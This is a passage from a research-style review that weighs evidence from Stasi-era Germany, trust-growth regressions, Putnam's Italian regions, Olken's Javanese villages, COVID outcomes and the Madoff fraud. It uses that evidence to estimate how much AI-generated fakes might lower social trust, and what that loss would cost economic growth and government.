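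Neighbouring counties might still have had different numbers of informers for local reasons, so the researchers predicted each county's informer density from the average of the other counties in its district and used only the predicted value. If the rest of one district averaged 0.5% and the rest of the next averaged 0.3%, they used that gap in the comparison and left out what local officers had done in the two border counties. They also checked data from the 1920s and 1930s and found that, within the pairs, informer density had no relation to voter turnout, unemployment or self-employment in those decades.

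The outcome data come from a survey that has followed East Germans since June 1990. Lichter and colleagues classified people by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they later moved. The survey measured trust in strangers in 2003 and 2008, 14 and 19 years after the Wall fell.

One standard deviation more spying, or about one extra informer per 700 residents, lowered trust in strangers by 0.098 standard deviations. In a country where 45% of people trust strangers, that would be a drop of about five percentage points. The extra spying also lowered monthly income by €84 and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. The published version (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) has the same conclusions.

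If the effect were proportional down to zero informers, spying would have lowered trust in the average county by about 13 points. This is a rough extrapolation, because every county had some informers. It also leaves out any fear that affected the whole country equally.

The estimates rest on fairly small differences in informer density. Neighbouring counties in different districts differed by an average of 0.149 percentage points, but neighbours in the same district also differed by 0.121. The income figure also doesn't isolate the effect of distrust, because the Stasi's reports kept some people out of university and blocked others' promotions. Lichter and colleagues find that lower education explains much of the economic damage. They argue that civic attitudes worsened before incomes did, but the only attitudes they could follow from 1990 were political interest and involvement. They had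 no measure of trust before 2003.

The parallel with AI fakes is weakest in who does the deceiving. An informer was a friend or colleague who was betraying people, so East Germans who became wary of their colleagues were reacting to real dishonesty. When a fraudster clones a manager's voice, the manager has done nothing wrong, so the victim has more reason to distrust phone calls than managers, and can ring back to check. East Germans could not check until 1992, when they gained the right to read their own files.

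Fakes would probably do less damage to trust than the Stasi did, because Stasi informers could ruin a career, which most fakes cannot, and the spying went on for decades. But fewer than one East German in a hundred was an informer, and fakes could become much more common than that online.

### The slow American decline

Trust in the United States has fallen for half a century without a single shock to explain it. The AI company K-Dense (2026) analysed the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about trust since 1972. Excluding people who answered "depends", the trusting share fell from 44.8% in the 1970s to 28.7% in the 2020s, or about three points a decade. Roth's American figures, from the World Values Survey, show a fall of only 3.8 points between 1980 and 2015, so the size of the decline depends heavily on the survey.

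In *Trust and Well-Being*, the data scientist Allen Downey used the General Social Survey to separate the effect of birth year from that of interview year. Trust peaked among Americans born in the 1940s and was about 30 points lower among those born 60 years later. The year of the interview made almost no difference. On this reading, nearly all of the decline happened because less trusting generations replaced more trusting ones, not because people changed their minds.

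"Nearly all" may overstate the role of birth year, because the calculation leaves out the effect of growing older. If people become slightly more trusting as they age, while events make everyone slightly less trusting each year, the two changes could cancel out and leave each person's answers the same. Younger generations would still be less trusting than older ones had been at their age, and the calculation would wrongly attribute the whole decline to birth year.

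Even so, the American pattern suggests that Uslaner and Roth could both be right about stability. Uslaner may be largely right that trust forms early in life, while a country's level of trust still changes, as Roth holds, because its population changes. The Danish panels suggest that adults' trust can also change when their view of the state changes.

### What fakes could do in ten years

Fakes could reduce trust through direct experience, when a fraudster posing as an honest stranger cheats someone. This alone would probably not change national figures much. Suppose that over ten years AI-assisted fraudsters cheat one adult in ten, and half of the victims who had trusted strangers stop doing so. In a country where 40% of adults trust strangers, that share would fall by two percentage points. The fall would be larger if people who had never met a fraudster became wary too, as many East Germans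 did without knowing whether anyone had informed on them.

Fakes could do more damage to trust if institutions fail to deal with them. If the police rarely catch the people behind deepfake fraud and victims cannot get their money back, the process that seems to have built trust in Denmark could run in reverse. How courts, police and banks respond may therefore matter as much as the number of fakes. Greece's experience suggests that institutions would have to fail visibly for years to do this kind of damage.

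Any effect on children would show up slowly in the national figure. Ten years from now, roughly a sixth of adults will be people who reached adulthood during that decade. If growing up among fakes made them ten points less trusting than they would otherwise have been, the national figure would be less than two points lower by then, and it would fall further as more such children grew up.

In a rich country with working institutions, trust could plausibly fall two to five points in ten years, which is about the pace of the American decline or slightly faster. A reasonable worst case is about 12 points, the amount Greece lost after 2008 and Albania after 2005. A loss that large would probably happen only if institutions also failed.

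## Growth in 75 economies: what a loss of trust would cost

Most studies find that countries with more trust grow faster, but the estimated benefit has shrunk as economists have added countries and years. Early studies estimated that a ten-point fall in the share of people who trust strangers would slow growth by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points a year. About 0.3 points now looks more realistic for countries where well under half of people do. In more trusting countries, the effect may be close to zero.

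### The early estimates

Nearly all these figures come from growth regressions. The researcher records how fast income per person grew in each country, along with trust and other things that affect growth, usually starting income, schooling and the price of investment goods such as machinery. The regression then finds the weights on these factors, called coefficients, that best predict growth across all the countries. If the coefficient on trust is 0.08, each extra point of trust goes with 0.08 percentage points more growth a year among countries that are alike in the other factors.

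Suppose two countries have the same income and schooling, but 40% of people trust strangers in one and 30% in the other. With a coefficient of 0.08, if the less trusting country grows by 2% a year, the more trusting one grows by 2.8%. After 20 years, the more trusting country is 17% richer than the other.

Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer published roughly the same coefficient in 1997, using data on growth in 29 market economies between 1980 and 1992. According to Roth's review of this literature, Paul Zak and Knack got about 0.06 in 2001 from 41 countries. When Beugelsdijk and colleagues reanalysed both studies in 2004, the 41-country result held up fairly well, but the 29-country result held up only in a very limited sense.

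Both studies collected some of their trust data after the growth it was used to explain. Zak and Knack, for example, used surveys from as late as 1997 to explain growth up to 1992. If growth makes people more trusting, this would exaggerate the benefit of trust. Zak and Knack tried to avoid the problem by using only the part of trust that they could predict from the shares of Catholics, Muslims and Orthodox Christians in each population. The estimated effect of trust barely changed. This is weak reassurance, since religion could also affect growth in other ways, such as through schooling or law.

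Berggren, Elinder and Jordahl repeated the analysis in 2008 with 63 countries and growth in the 1990s. Once they removed outliers, chiefly China, the coefficient on trust was on average half the size of the earlier ones, and only 10% of their 1,140 regressions showed a statistically significant link between trust and growth. China had both very fast growth and very high measured trust, but that measure overstates how far people there trust strangers.

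Researchers and journals may also favour striking results. Xue, Reed and van Aert (2023), in *Social Capital and Economic Growth*, looked for signs of this in 993 estimates from 81 studies. About a third concerned trust, and the rest used related measures such as membership of associations. The less precise estimates tended to be larger, as one would expect if disappointing results often went unpublished.

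Xue and colleagues put all the estimates on a common scale, similar to a correlation, that shows how closely growth follows trust or membership after accounting for other factors. The average was 0.16 before correction for publication bias and between 0.05 and 0.08 afterward, below the 0.10 that they treat as a small effect. A correlation of 0.07 would account for only half of one percent of the differences in growth that other factors leave unexplained. These numbers don't convert directly into points of growth, but halving the early coefficients would leave 0.03 to 0.04, close to what Berggren and colleagues found.

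### Roth's curve

Roth tests whether a straight line is the right shape at all. He matched each country's trust in 1980, 1985 and so on up to 2015 with its growth over the following five years, so that trust always came first. This gave him 392 observations from 75 economies. His preferred estimate is:

growth = 0.119 × trust − 0.00134 × trust² + the effect of other factors

Trust is in percent. The first term adds the same amount of growth for every point of trust, while the second subtracts more with each additional point. Predicted growth therefore rises with trust until it peaks at 2.64% a year, when trust is 44.4%, and then falls. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, with predicted growth of 2.54% at both 35.5% and 53.3% trust.

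Roth's outcome must be an average annual growth rate, although he describes it as a five-year rate. Its mean is 1.65% and its highest value is 7.56%, and fast-growing economies expand by far more than 7.56% in five years.

The result depends on which countries are in the sample. Roth dropped 20 countries with only one observation of trust, 12 without data on education, and four oil producers (Iran, Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia). He also left out 31 undemocratic, non-market countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and the Philippines. He argues that trust matters little in daily business where the state controls what people do. That is plausible for some of the 31 but not for Kenya or the Philippines, which have a great deal of private trade. When he put back the oil producers, the 31 countries and the early data from formerly communist countries, the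 curve was no longer statistically significant.

It also lost significance when Roth added measures of openness to trade and finance. He suggests that open economies are prone to overconfidence and then financial crises, which would explain how too much trust does harm. A simpler possibility is that part of the apparent effect of trust was due to openness.

A straight line through the same 392 observations has a coefficient of 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero. When Roth leaves out observations with trust above 44.4%, the coefficient rises to 0.035. At that rate, ten percentage points of trust correspond to 0.35 percentage points of growth a year, in line with the halved early estimates.

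### What ten points would cost

The curve implies that the same loss of trust reduces growth by very different amounts, depending on where a country starts. If trust falls from 20% to 10%, the first term lowers growth by 0.119 × 10 = 1.19 points. The squared term, which subtracts less when trust is lower, offsets 0.00134 × (400 − 100) = 0.40 points of that. Annual growth is therefore 0.79 points lower.

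| Fall in trust | Change in annual growth | Income after 20 years | Change in annual growth when each country is compared only with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | −0.79 points | 13% lower | −0.44 points |
| 40% to 30% | −0.25 points | 4% lower | +0.04 points |
| 60% to 50% | +0.28 points | 5% higher | +0.52 points |

The income column assumes that the loss happens at once and lasts 20 years. It also allows for some catching up, because in Roth's estimates a country with 10% less income grows about 0.14 percentage points faster a year, other things being equal.

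The last column uses Roth's fixed-effects estimates, which follow each country over time, much as the Danish panel surveys followed people. His preferred method also draws on differences between countries. With fixed effects, growth peaks at a lower level of trust, 33%, and a fall in trust from 40% to 30% doesn't reduce growth. These estimates deserve at least as much attention as his preferred ones because this section asks what happens when a country's own trust changes. Roth, however, considers them biased because they don't properly account for how past growth affects starting income.

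The curve is poor evidence that Sweden would gain from a wave of deepfakes. Its falling side depends heavily on Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, the only five countries whose average trust is well above the peak. Roth suspects that GDP figures miss much of these countries' investment in knowledge, and he advises them to keep their trust even if that means somewhat slower growth.

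The reasons he gives for the downward slope don't apply well to fakes either. One is Mancur Olson's argument that stable societies accumulate interest groups, which cooperate well enough to block reform. The others are that trusting people grow complacent and innovate less, and that they collude more easily. A Swede who has learned to doubt voices on the telephone is just as able to lobby the government with colleagues she has known for years.

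If fakes lowered trust by five percentage points, the upper end of the plausible range for a rich country with working institutions, Roth's preferred curve implies almost no effect on growth in Germany or the United Kingdom, because both are already near the level of trust at which growth peaks. Annual growth would be 0.13 points lower in the United States, where trust would fall from 37% to 32%, and 0.27 points lower in Italy, where it would fall from 27% to 22%. In the reasonable worst case of a 12-point loss of trust, annual growth in the United States would be 0.43 points lower, leaving incomes after 20 years 7% or 8% below what they would otherwise have been.

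### The trust that immigrants handed down

Surveys of trust in many countries go back only to the 1980s, too short a period to show how slow changes in trust affect development. *Inherited Trust and Growth* (Algan and Cahuc, 2010) looks further back by studying the descendants of emigrants. If children learn trust from their parents, as Uslaner argues, then how much the descendants of people who left Italy before the First World War trust others may partly reflect how much Italians did at that time. The trust of later emigrants' descendants would partly reflect trust in Italy when those emigrants left.

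The General Social Survey asks Americans where their ancestors came from and how many of their parents and grandparents were born in the United States. Algan and Cahuc used the answers to sort about 11,000 people by country of origin and by when their families must have arrived. The group for 1935 includes immigrants' children born before 1910 and grandchildren born before 1935. The group for 2000 includes children born between 1910 and 1975 and grandchildren born after 1935. Both groups also include some people whose families had been in the country longer.

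They then compared people of the same age, sex, education, income, employment and religion, and treated the remaining differences in trust between ancestry groups as inherited. Inherited trust among French-Americans was 4.0 points above the 1935 Swedish-American level in the early group and 4.7 points below it in the late group. Inherited trust among Swedish-Americans rose by 5.2 points.

The last step related changes in inherited trust to changes in income per person in 24 countries and regions of origin between 1935 and 2000. Recent growth in Italy cannot have caused the trust that a woman of Italian descent in Chicago inherited, so this method avoids the most obvious form of reverse causation. Comparing each country with its own past also removes the influence of any national trait that stayed the same. Countries whose emigrants passed on more trust over time gained income relative to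 Sweden.

Algan and Cahuc estimated that if each country had inherited as much trust as Sweden, incomes in 2000 would have been 17% higher in Italy, 11% higher in France, 7% higher in Germany and 6% higher in the United Kingdom. Italy's inherited trust was 13.8 points below Sweden's and Germany's was 5.6 points below, so each point was worth about 1.2% of income in both countries. At that rate, a lasting ten-point loss would make a rich country about 12% poorer. That is three times the 20-year cost from Roth's curve for a fall from 40% to 30%, but the 12% figure reflects differences between countries that built up over generations.

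The estimates for poorer countries are harder to believe. Income would have been 69% higher in Russia, 59% higher in Mexico and 546% higher in Africa, which the survey treats as a single origin. In Algan and Cahuc's regression, a point of trust is worth the same number of dollars everywhere, so a gain that is modest relative to income in Italy is several times the average income in Africa.

Some of the measurements of inherited trust are also implausible. Trust inherited from Yugoslavia was 30 points above the Swedish level of 1935 in the early group and 2 points below it in the late one. Müller, Uslaner and Torgler (2012), in a comment on *Inherited Trust and Growth*, point out that most of the figures for 1935 come from tiny samples. Algan and Cahuc set a minimum of about 15 respondents per country of origin. If 45% of a group that small say they trust people, the true share could be between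 about 20% and 70%.

Müller and colleagues also question the 2000 wave of the World Values Survey, which Algan and Cahuc used to check that inherited trust resembles trust in the home country. With more reliable waves, they found much weaker relationships between inherited trust in 1935 and trust in the home country. They urge caution about the measure of inherited trust but don't dispute its link to growth.

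The estimate also weakened in Algan and Cahuc's own checks. When they compared 1910 with 2000 for 15 origins and controlled for both earlier income and political institutions, the effect of trust fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. The data are too thin to settle whether a point of trust is worth 1.2% of income or much less.

### Growth may also change trust

In *The trust paradox*, Sarracino and Slater (2024) found that people became less trusting as their countries grew richer, even though rich countries are more trusting on average. Using surveys from 1981 to 2017, they estimate that a 1% rise in GDP per person lowers the share of trusting people by about 0.18 percentage points. A country whose income grew by a fifth would lose about three points.

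To separate cause from effect, the researchers used only the part of GDP they could predict from exports and capital per worker. This works if exports and capital affect trust only by making a country richer. That is doubtful, because an export boom can also close factories in one town and open them in another, affecting trust in ways that have little to do with average income.

The effect was clear only in high-income countries, and only when a country's inequality was above its own average. Sarracino and Slater (2025) stress the inequality finding in the published version of the chapter. They suggest that people compete more and cooperate less when a few are getting most of the gains. Denmark fits the general claim poorly, since it grew richer while trust rose by 22 points.

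A more encouraging study, *A New Old Macroeconomics of Social Cohesion* (Gangl and colleagues, 2023), covered 32 countries over four decades and concluded that rising prosperity still outweighs rising inequality, at least for many people. *Growth experiences and trust in government* found no clear link between growth and trust in other people. It did find that recent growth matters most for trust in government, while growth during a person's formative years has no detectable effect. A slowdown could therefore reduce trust in government fairly quickly, whatever happens to trust between strangers.

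If Sarracino and Slater are right, growth regressions that follow countries over time probably understate the benefits of trust. In their account, a rich country that grows fast loses trust, so if its growth continues, the regression pairs low trust with fast growth. This could partly explain the downward half of Roth's curve. But advantages the regressions leave out, such as honest officials, may raise both trust and growth, which would make trust look more valuable than it is. It is hard to say which error is larger.

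Nowrasteh and Forrester doubt the whole literature linking trust to growth, and Roth cites their criticism as a motive for his own study. They argued in 2023 that trust does not explain economic development across regions of the United States. Xue and colleagues also found a substantially smaller effect in American data than elsewhere. These results don't show that trust is unimportant for countries, because American regions share a currency, federal courts and much of their commercial law. A Texan who distrusts a supplier in Ohio can still sign a contract that a judge will enforce.

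### Trust where courts are strong

If courts can take the place of trust, a loss of trust should do less damage where courts are good. Ahlerup, Olsson and Yanagizawa tested this in 2009 with data from 46 countries. They found that trust had a larger effect on growth where formal institutions, such as courts and the protection of property, were weaker. In a country with stronger institutions than three quarters of the sample, one standard deviation more trust went with only 0.36 points more growth a year.

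A standard deviation of trust is about 15 points in Roth's data. If it was similar in their data, ten points of trust would correspond to about 0.24 points of growth in a well-governed country, close to the 0.25-point loss that Roth's curve gives for a fall in trust from 40% to 30%. The agreement may be partly luck, because 46 countries is a small sample for estimating how one effect depends on another.

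Zak and Knack's theoretical model is consistent with this. In it, when trust is too low, people save too little for the economy to keep growing. A country is more likely to get stuck in this trap when its institutions fail to punish cheats. A low-trust country with weak courts would thus have fewer points of trust to lose, but losing each one would slow its growth more.

Strong courts protect people only if victims can find out who cheated them. If the seller of the café owner's espresso machine turns out to be a cloned voice and an invented name, she has nobody to sue. Fakes that hide the culprit could make courts less useful just as people come to need them more. Data from before such fakes existed cannot show how costly that would be.

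### Why a sudden loss could be different

All these estimates are based on slow changes in trust within countries or on differences between countries that had lasted for generations. They could overstate the cost of a sudden loss caused by fakes, because low-trust countries also tend to have more cheating, and the estimates include the harm from that cheating in the cost of low trust. If fakes made Norwegians afraid to trust strangers, those who still took the risk would usually find strangers as honest as before, and some of the lost trust might return.

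Regressions could also exaggerate the cost by treating it as slower growth. With Roth's coefficient, the loss builds up year after year. But if fakes only add a fixed cost to each sale, like the café owner's €60, income falls once and then grows as before. Growth would stay slower for twenty years only if distrust also discouraged investment or new ideas.

The cost could also be larger. People in low-trust countries have had generations to develop other ways of doing business, such as family firms and notaries. A high-trust country that lost ten points in two years would have few of these in place. For the first few years, its economy could do worse than that of a country where trust had always been that low, much as investors may pull out their money in the weeks after a fraud even though the economy's long-run prospects have hardly changed.

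Fakes would also reach many countries at once. Roth's regressions remove whatever affects all countries in a given period, such as a world recession, and estimate the effect of trust from the differences that remain. They can suggest what happens when Italy loses trust and France does not. If part of the benefit of trust comes from winning business from less trusting countries, a worldwide fall would reduce each country's growth by less than Roth's curve implies. If instead traders everywhere became warier of foreign partners, each country's growth would suffer from its partners' distrust as well as its own.

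## Italian regions and Javanese villages: does government worsen when trust is low?

Low trust could also make a country poorer through worse government, such as badly run roads and schools and worse officials. The best-known evidence that low trust worsens government comes from Italy, where regions with a livelier civic life have better regional governments. But on the Indonesian island of Java, villages with lower trust lost no more road money to corruption than others did. These findings are compatible, because a road project can rely on outside money and auditors, while a government trying to slow an epidemic depends on how millions of people behave when nobody is checking.

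### Twenty regional governments

In 1970 Italy completed a system of elected governments for its 20 regions, five of which, including Sicily and Sardinia, already had one. On paper, these governments had nearly the same powers. Because the regions differed greatly in wealth and customs, the political scientist Robert Putnam could compare how similar institutions worked in very different societies. He described the results in *Making Democracy Work* (1993), written with Robert Leonardi and Raffaella Nanetti. The regions' performance came to matter more during the study as their funds grew, from roughly $1 billion in 1973 to $65 billion in 1989, according to Position Papers' *Italy's disengaged Catholics* (2021).

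The researchers interviewed councillors and community leaders, commissioned surveys and collected statistics. They scored each government on a dozen measures, such as whether it passed its budget on time and how much day care it provided. They also sent regional offices questions a citizen might ask and recorded how well officials replied. Governments that did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. The best were mostly in the north and centre, where more people joined sports clubs and other associations, read newspapers and voted in referendums.

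RUSI's *The mafia connection explaining bad governance in northern Italy* summarizes Putnam's explanation that people in well-connected communities expect good services and their leaders respond. Where people lack those connections, they cannot coordinate to demand them.

Civic regions were also richer, however. In *Explaining Institutional Success*, a 1983 article, Putnam, Leonardi and colleagues found that regional governments did better where the economy was more developed, society was more stable and people took more part in public life. Together these three factors accounted for more than four-fifths of the differences in performance. With only 20 regions, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Putnam's civic measures are also weak evidence of trust in strangers, since a person can belong to a choir and still be wary of everyone outside it.

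### Whether voters punish bad politicians

*Social Capital and Political Accountability* (Nannicini, Stella and colleagues, 2012) tested one way civic life could improve government. Suppose prosecutors want to charge a member of parliament who has found public jobs for many local families. A voter who thinks mainly of her own family may vote to keep him, while one who cares about the country as a whole is more likely to vote him out. If most voters care about the country as a whole, politicians have a reason to behave well.

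The researchers used records of Italian members of parliament from 1948 to 2001. They counted a member as misbehaving if prosecutors had asked to bring criminal charges against the member or if the member was often absent. They measured civic attitudes by blood donation, which helps strangers and brings the donor little in return. Misbehaving members lost considerably more support in districts where people gave more blood. In an earlier version of the paper (2010), the researchers reported that misbehaviour was also rarer in those districts. Albanese, Galli and colleagues found that Italian public bodies were more transparent where civic attitudes were stronger, perhaps partly because voters there punish secrecy.

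These results support Putnam's mechanism better than his regional comparison does, though districts that give more blood may also have better newspapers. They are weaker evidence about the effect of AI fakes, because blood donation reflects people's values more than their beliefs about others. Someone who comes to fear fraudsters may still give blood and vote against corrupt politicians. The liar's dividend threatens this mechanism more directly.

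### A thousand years of history

Putnam traces the difference between north and south back to about 1100. In *Tracing the Roots of the Civic Community*, the book's fifth chapter, he describes how Norman mercenaries founded a kingdom in the south that controlled its towns centrally. In the north, neighbours swore oaths to defend and help one another, and these associations grew into self-governing city-states called communes. Siena, with about 5,000 adult men, had 860 part-time city posts. Putnam argues that habits of cooperation from that time still help northern governments work.

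A habit may not survive that long, and much else happened in between. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow objected in 1996 that Putnam had neglected the state. Foreign dynasties ruled the south for centuries, and after unification in the 1860s a state dominated by northerners governed it. Tarrow also traced much civic life in regions such as Emilia-Romagna to political parties that organized there from the late nineteenth century. If he is right, bad government may have weakened southern civic life rather than the other way round. The Danish panel surveys also suggest that confidence in the state raises trust in people more than the reverse.

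Another difficulty is that, by Putnam's own account, an autocratic state with little civic life could be well administered, at least for a century or so. He quotes a historian who credited Norman Sicily with "the most highly developed bureaucracy of any western kingdom". The kingdom collected taxes efficiently, and in 1224 its ruler founded a state university in Naples to train officials.

The communes relied on written agreements as well as trust. Bologna had about 2,000 notaries, or roughly one for every 25 inhabitants. Putnam takes this as a sign of confidence in written agreements. It also suggests that even very civic people wanted protection from one another.

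### Television behind the mountains

An experiment on trust and government would have to lower trust in some places and leave similar places alone. Something close to this happened in Java after 1993, when private television spread beyond the capital and Indonesia went from one national channel to 11. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken 2009) studied the effects in about 600 villages, using differences in reception caused by the island's mountains.

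Java's transmitters mostly serve the big cities, and a mountain can block the signal to one village while another nearby has a clear view of the city. Olken compared villages within the same district, typically about 33 kilometres across, and adjusted for altitude and distance from towns. He then checked whether reception was related to 24 village characteristics, many recorded in 1990, before private television arrived. Once he left out two subdistricts with extreme reception, none of the 24 was reliably linked to the number of channels.

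People who could receive one more channel spent 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, on top of an average of three hours. Half of the increase was radio, because places with good television signals usually have good radio signals too. Their villages had 7% fewer social groups (the average village had 179). Adults took part in about 4% fewer kinds of activity, and they did not visit friends more to make up for it.

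Trust was also lower. Olken's survey used almost the same trust question as the World Values Survey and repeated it about particular groups and officials.

| Who can be trusted | Average share who say yes | Effect of one more channel, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| People in general | 25% | −3.6 |
| People in your village | 52% | −5.3 |
| People in your neighbourhood | 71% | −1.2 (could be chance) |
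| The government | 55% | −3.6 |
| The village head | 71% | −4.0 |
| The village parliament | 69% | −5.3 |

This is rare evidence that media can lower general trust in other people, and the drop is about as large as the one AI fakes might plausibly cause in a rich country over ten years. But television lowered trust by keeping villagers away from the meetings where they got to know one another, which fakes would not necessarily do. What people watched may also have lowered trust, which would be closer to the worry about fakes, but Olken could not separate the two effects.

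The finding on participation is better supported than the one on trust. Olken repeated the test with national surveys from before and after private television arrived, and each new channel lowered the share of people who took part in any social organization by 2.4 percentage points. Those surveys didn't ask about trust, so the trust finding comes only from comparing villages at a single point in time. It also depends on households' reports of which channels they could watch clearly. When Olken instead used village heads' less precise reports of reception, he found no reliable effect in Java on viewing or on the number of groups.

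### Where the road money went

Every village in the study was building a road one to three kilometres long, funded by a World Bank loan to the central government. Villagers planned the road at an open meeting. The builders then had to account for their spending at three more meetings, after they had used 40%, 80% and all of the money. If Putnam's theory is right, villages with fewer groups and less trust should have watched the builders less closely and lost more to theft.

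Olken measured theft directly instead of asking people whether they thought officials were corrupt. After each village finished its road, engineers dug samples from it to estimate how much material it contained. They asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages to work out what the road should have cost. If a village reported spending 127 million rupiah on a road that the engineers valued at 100 million, 27 million was missing. Olken expressed this gap as a difference in logarithms, which in the example is ln(127/100) = 0.24, the same as the average gap across the roads.

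Attendance at the meetings was 3% lower for each extra channel. But about as many people spoke, and the meetings were no less likely to discuss corruption or to take serious action, such as calling for an outside audit. The missing amount was smaller in villages with better reception, by 0.033 per channel.

That apparent improvement lost its statistical significance when Olken changed which villages he included, so television probably didn't make anyone more honest. The 95% confidence interval for road spending runs from a fall of 0.070 to a rise of 0.004, so any increase in theft was probably tiny. The data are less conclusive about one method of stealing, billing for more sand and gravel than the builders used. The estimate for that method is close to zero, but an increase of 0.04 per channel remains possible.

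Something other than the meetings may have kept theft in check. In an earlier experiment on the same roads, published in 2007, Olken sent out extra invitations to the meetings, and the larger turnout had no significant effect on missing money. Audits by outsiders, which don't require villagers to trust one another, worked much better. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by about eight percentage points.

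Low trust may also hinder corruption. A village head who inflates a bill has to rely on the supplier and the project team to keep quiet. If trust among them falls, stealing becomes riskier just as the public becomes less watchful. This would explain the lack of an overall effect, but Olken did not test it.

The Javanese result weakens Putnam's theory but does not refute it. Olken studied one type of project, with money and rules from outside the village, and researchers attended the meetings. The villages had also received private television for only about ten years. A regional government that sets its own budget over decades has more opportunity to deteriorate. Television might also have improved village government in some other way that hid the harm from lower trust, although national programmes hardly ever covered village roads.

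### Broadband and mobile internet

Later studies have used the uneven spread of the internet in much the same way. In Britain, the speed of a home connection drops quickly with distance from the local network node, so neighbours with similar lives can have very different service. Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022), in *Broadband internet and social capital*, combined these differences with surveys that followed individuals between 1997 and 2017, and found that fast internet caused a significant decline in civic and political engagement. Javanese villagers with more channels also took less part in public life. However, the British study's headline findings concern participation rather than trust in strangers.

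In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2022) compared regions in 116 countries as fast mobile internet reached them. They found that it lowered approval of the government on average, but raised it in the few countries with the least corruption. After the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, perceived corruption rose more in regions with 3G coverage. As 3G spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, but other opposition parties did not benefit.

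Much of this loss of confidence was therefore a response to true information. Citizens with corrupt governments learned about the corruption, while those with honest governments saw less to complain about. Fakes could instead make an honest government look corrupt and, through the liar's dividend, let a corrupt one dismiss a real leak as fake. Governments would then have less reason to behave honestly, even if citizens trusted one another as much as before.

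### Trust and infections in the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic tested something different, whether governments could get people to change their behaviour. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared infections in 177 countries and territories between January 2020 and September 2021. They adjusted for influences that governments could hardly control, such as the season, altitude and national income, then tested 28 indicators one at a time, including official scores for pandemic preparedness.

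The preparedness scores had no useful relation to infections. Trust between people accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infections between countries, compared with 7.4% for trust in government. If the relationship is causal, the researchers calculated, the world would have had 40.3% fewer infections (uncertainty interval 24.3% to 51.4%) had every country had at least as much trust between people as the country at the 75th percentile. The corresponding figure for trust in government is 12.9%.

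The 40% figure is probably too high. Low trust often goes with corruption and inequality, and the researchers tested each indicator separately, so the figure for trust may include harm caused by the other two. China also has very high measured trust, and the model estimates only one infection per 1,000 people there, but harsh lockdowns are a more likely reason for that low rate. Bollyky and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory and say they did not design it to identify causes.

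The infection figures are uncertain too. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) warn in *BMJ Global Health* that countries differ in how well they detect and report cases and in the ages of their populations. Bollyky and colleagues tried to correct for under-reporting, but their results therefore depend on a model. The model estimates 988 infections per 1,000 people in Afghanistan, with a range from 507 to 1,111.

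Other comparisons agree only in part. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, found that across 35 mostly rich countries, each additional ten points of trust was associated with about 45 fewer deaths per million by mid-November 2020. The association was only borderline significant in this simple comparison, and pre-pandemic trust mattered less as the pandemic went on. Casey also describes a study of 107 countries that found worse outcomes where people trusted each other more. The study suggested that people who trust their companions see less need to protect themselves from them.

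*Does social trust slow down or speed up the transmission of COVID-19?* (Min, 2020) found that new infections peaked sooner in high-trust countries, especially where people trusted those close to them. An early peak could mean that people quickly cooperated to stop the virus, or that they mixed freely and caught it faster. Trust probably helped on balance, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

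### Which tasks of government need trust

Trust between citizens matters most when a government needs people to do things it cannot easily check or enforce. During an epidemic, it cannot check that everyone is staying at home, and staying at home is easier to justify if others are doing the same. Among countries rich enough to have plenty of vaccine, the more trusting ones had higher vaccination rates. But Bollyky and colleagues found no link between trust and the share of infected people who died, which depends more on patients' age, health and treatment.

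Strict government rules were a poor replacement for voluntary cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lenton, Boulton and Scheffer (2022), in *Resilience of countries to COVID-19 correlated with trust*, measured how fast cases and deaths fell from their peaks in more than 150 countries. Every country where over 40% of people said most people can be trusted brought new cases and deaths down almost completely, but so did several less trusting ones. Countries that constantly kept strict rules in place tended to have less trust and to recover more slowly. Strictness may not have caused the slow recoveries, since governments may impose permanent rules because they expect people to ignore temporary ones.

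People also do less unpaid public work when they withdraw from one another. In Java the largest declines were in groups tied to village government, such as neighbourhood associations, school committees and volunteer teams that maintain shared facilities. The number of groups running a savings pool, in which members pay in regularly and take turns receiving the pot, fell by 14% for each additional channel. The accounts of the road projects would not show any of these losses, so residents may have been doing less for one another even in a village that appeared to govern itself just as well.

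Spending that takes decades to produce benefits may also depend on trust. Ponzetto and Troiano found in *Social Capital, Government Expenditures and Growth* that countries and American states with more social capital spend a larger share of their output on public education. They argue that voters there are better informed about its future benefits. If so, shared information rather than trust may explain the link, and people who no longer know which information to believe could become more short-sighted.

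Tax collection, construction and the payment of pensions can run with much less trust if the state has competent officials and someone with the power to check them. The state must then pay for more auditors and inspectors, and distrustful citizens may even demand them. AI fakes would barely weaken an audit like Olken's, because the engineers dug up the road themselves. Fakes would do more damage in an epidemic, if people doubted both the health ministry's announcements and their neighbours' willingness to follow them.

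## The Madoff fraud: what a shock to trust did to investing

Trust usually changes too slowly for anyone to see how losing it affects an economy. In December 2008 it fell suddenly in parts of the United States, when the financier Bernard Madoff's sons turned him in and thousands of clients learned that he had never invested their money. People who lived near his victims then took money out of other investment firms, and bank deposits in those neighbourhoods rose. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) estimates the withdrawals at $363 billion, about 21 times the $17 billion that a court ordered Madoff to repay.

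### How the fraud and the fear spread

Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, kept his clients' money in a bank account and used it to pay anyone who wanted to cash out. This kind of fraud, called a Ponzi scheme, lasts only while new deposits cover withdrawals, and they stopped doing so in the financial crisis. Estimates of the loss run from $10 billion to $17 billion, or about $50 billion including the profits he invented.

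Many victims were Jewish people and charities, who felt that Madoff was one of them. Swindlers often exploit such bonds. Gurun and colleagues cite an analysis of 367 Ponzi schemes in which a shared religion was one of the most common links between swindler and victims. Being wary of strangers would not have protected these people, because Madoff exploited particularized trust.

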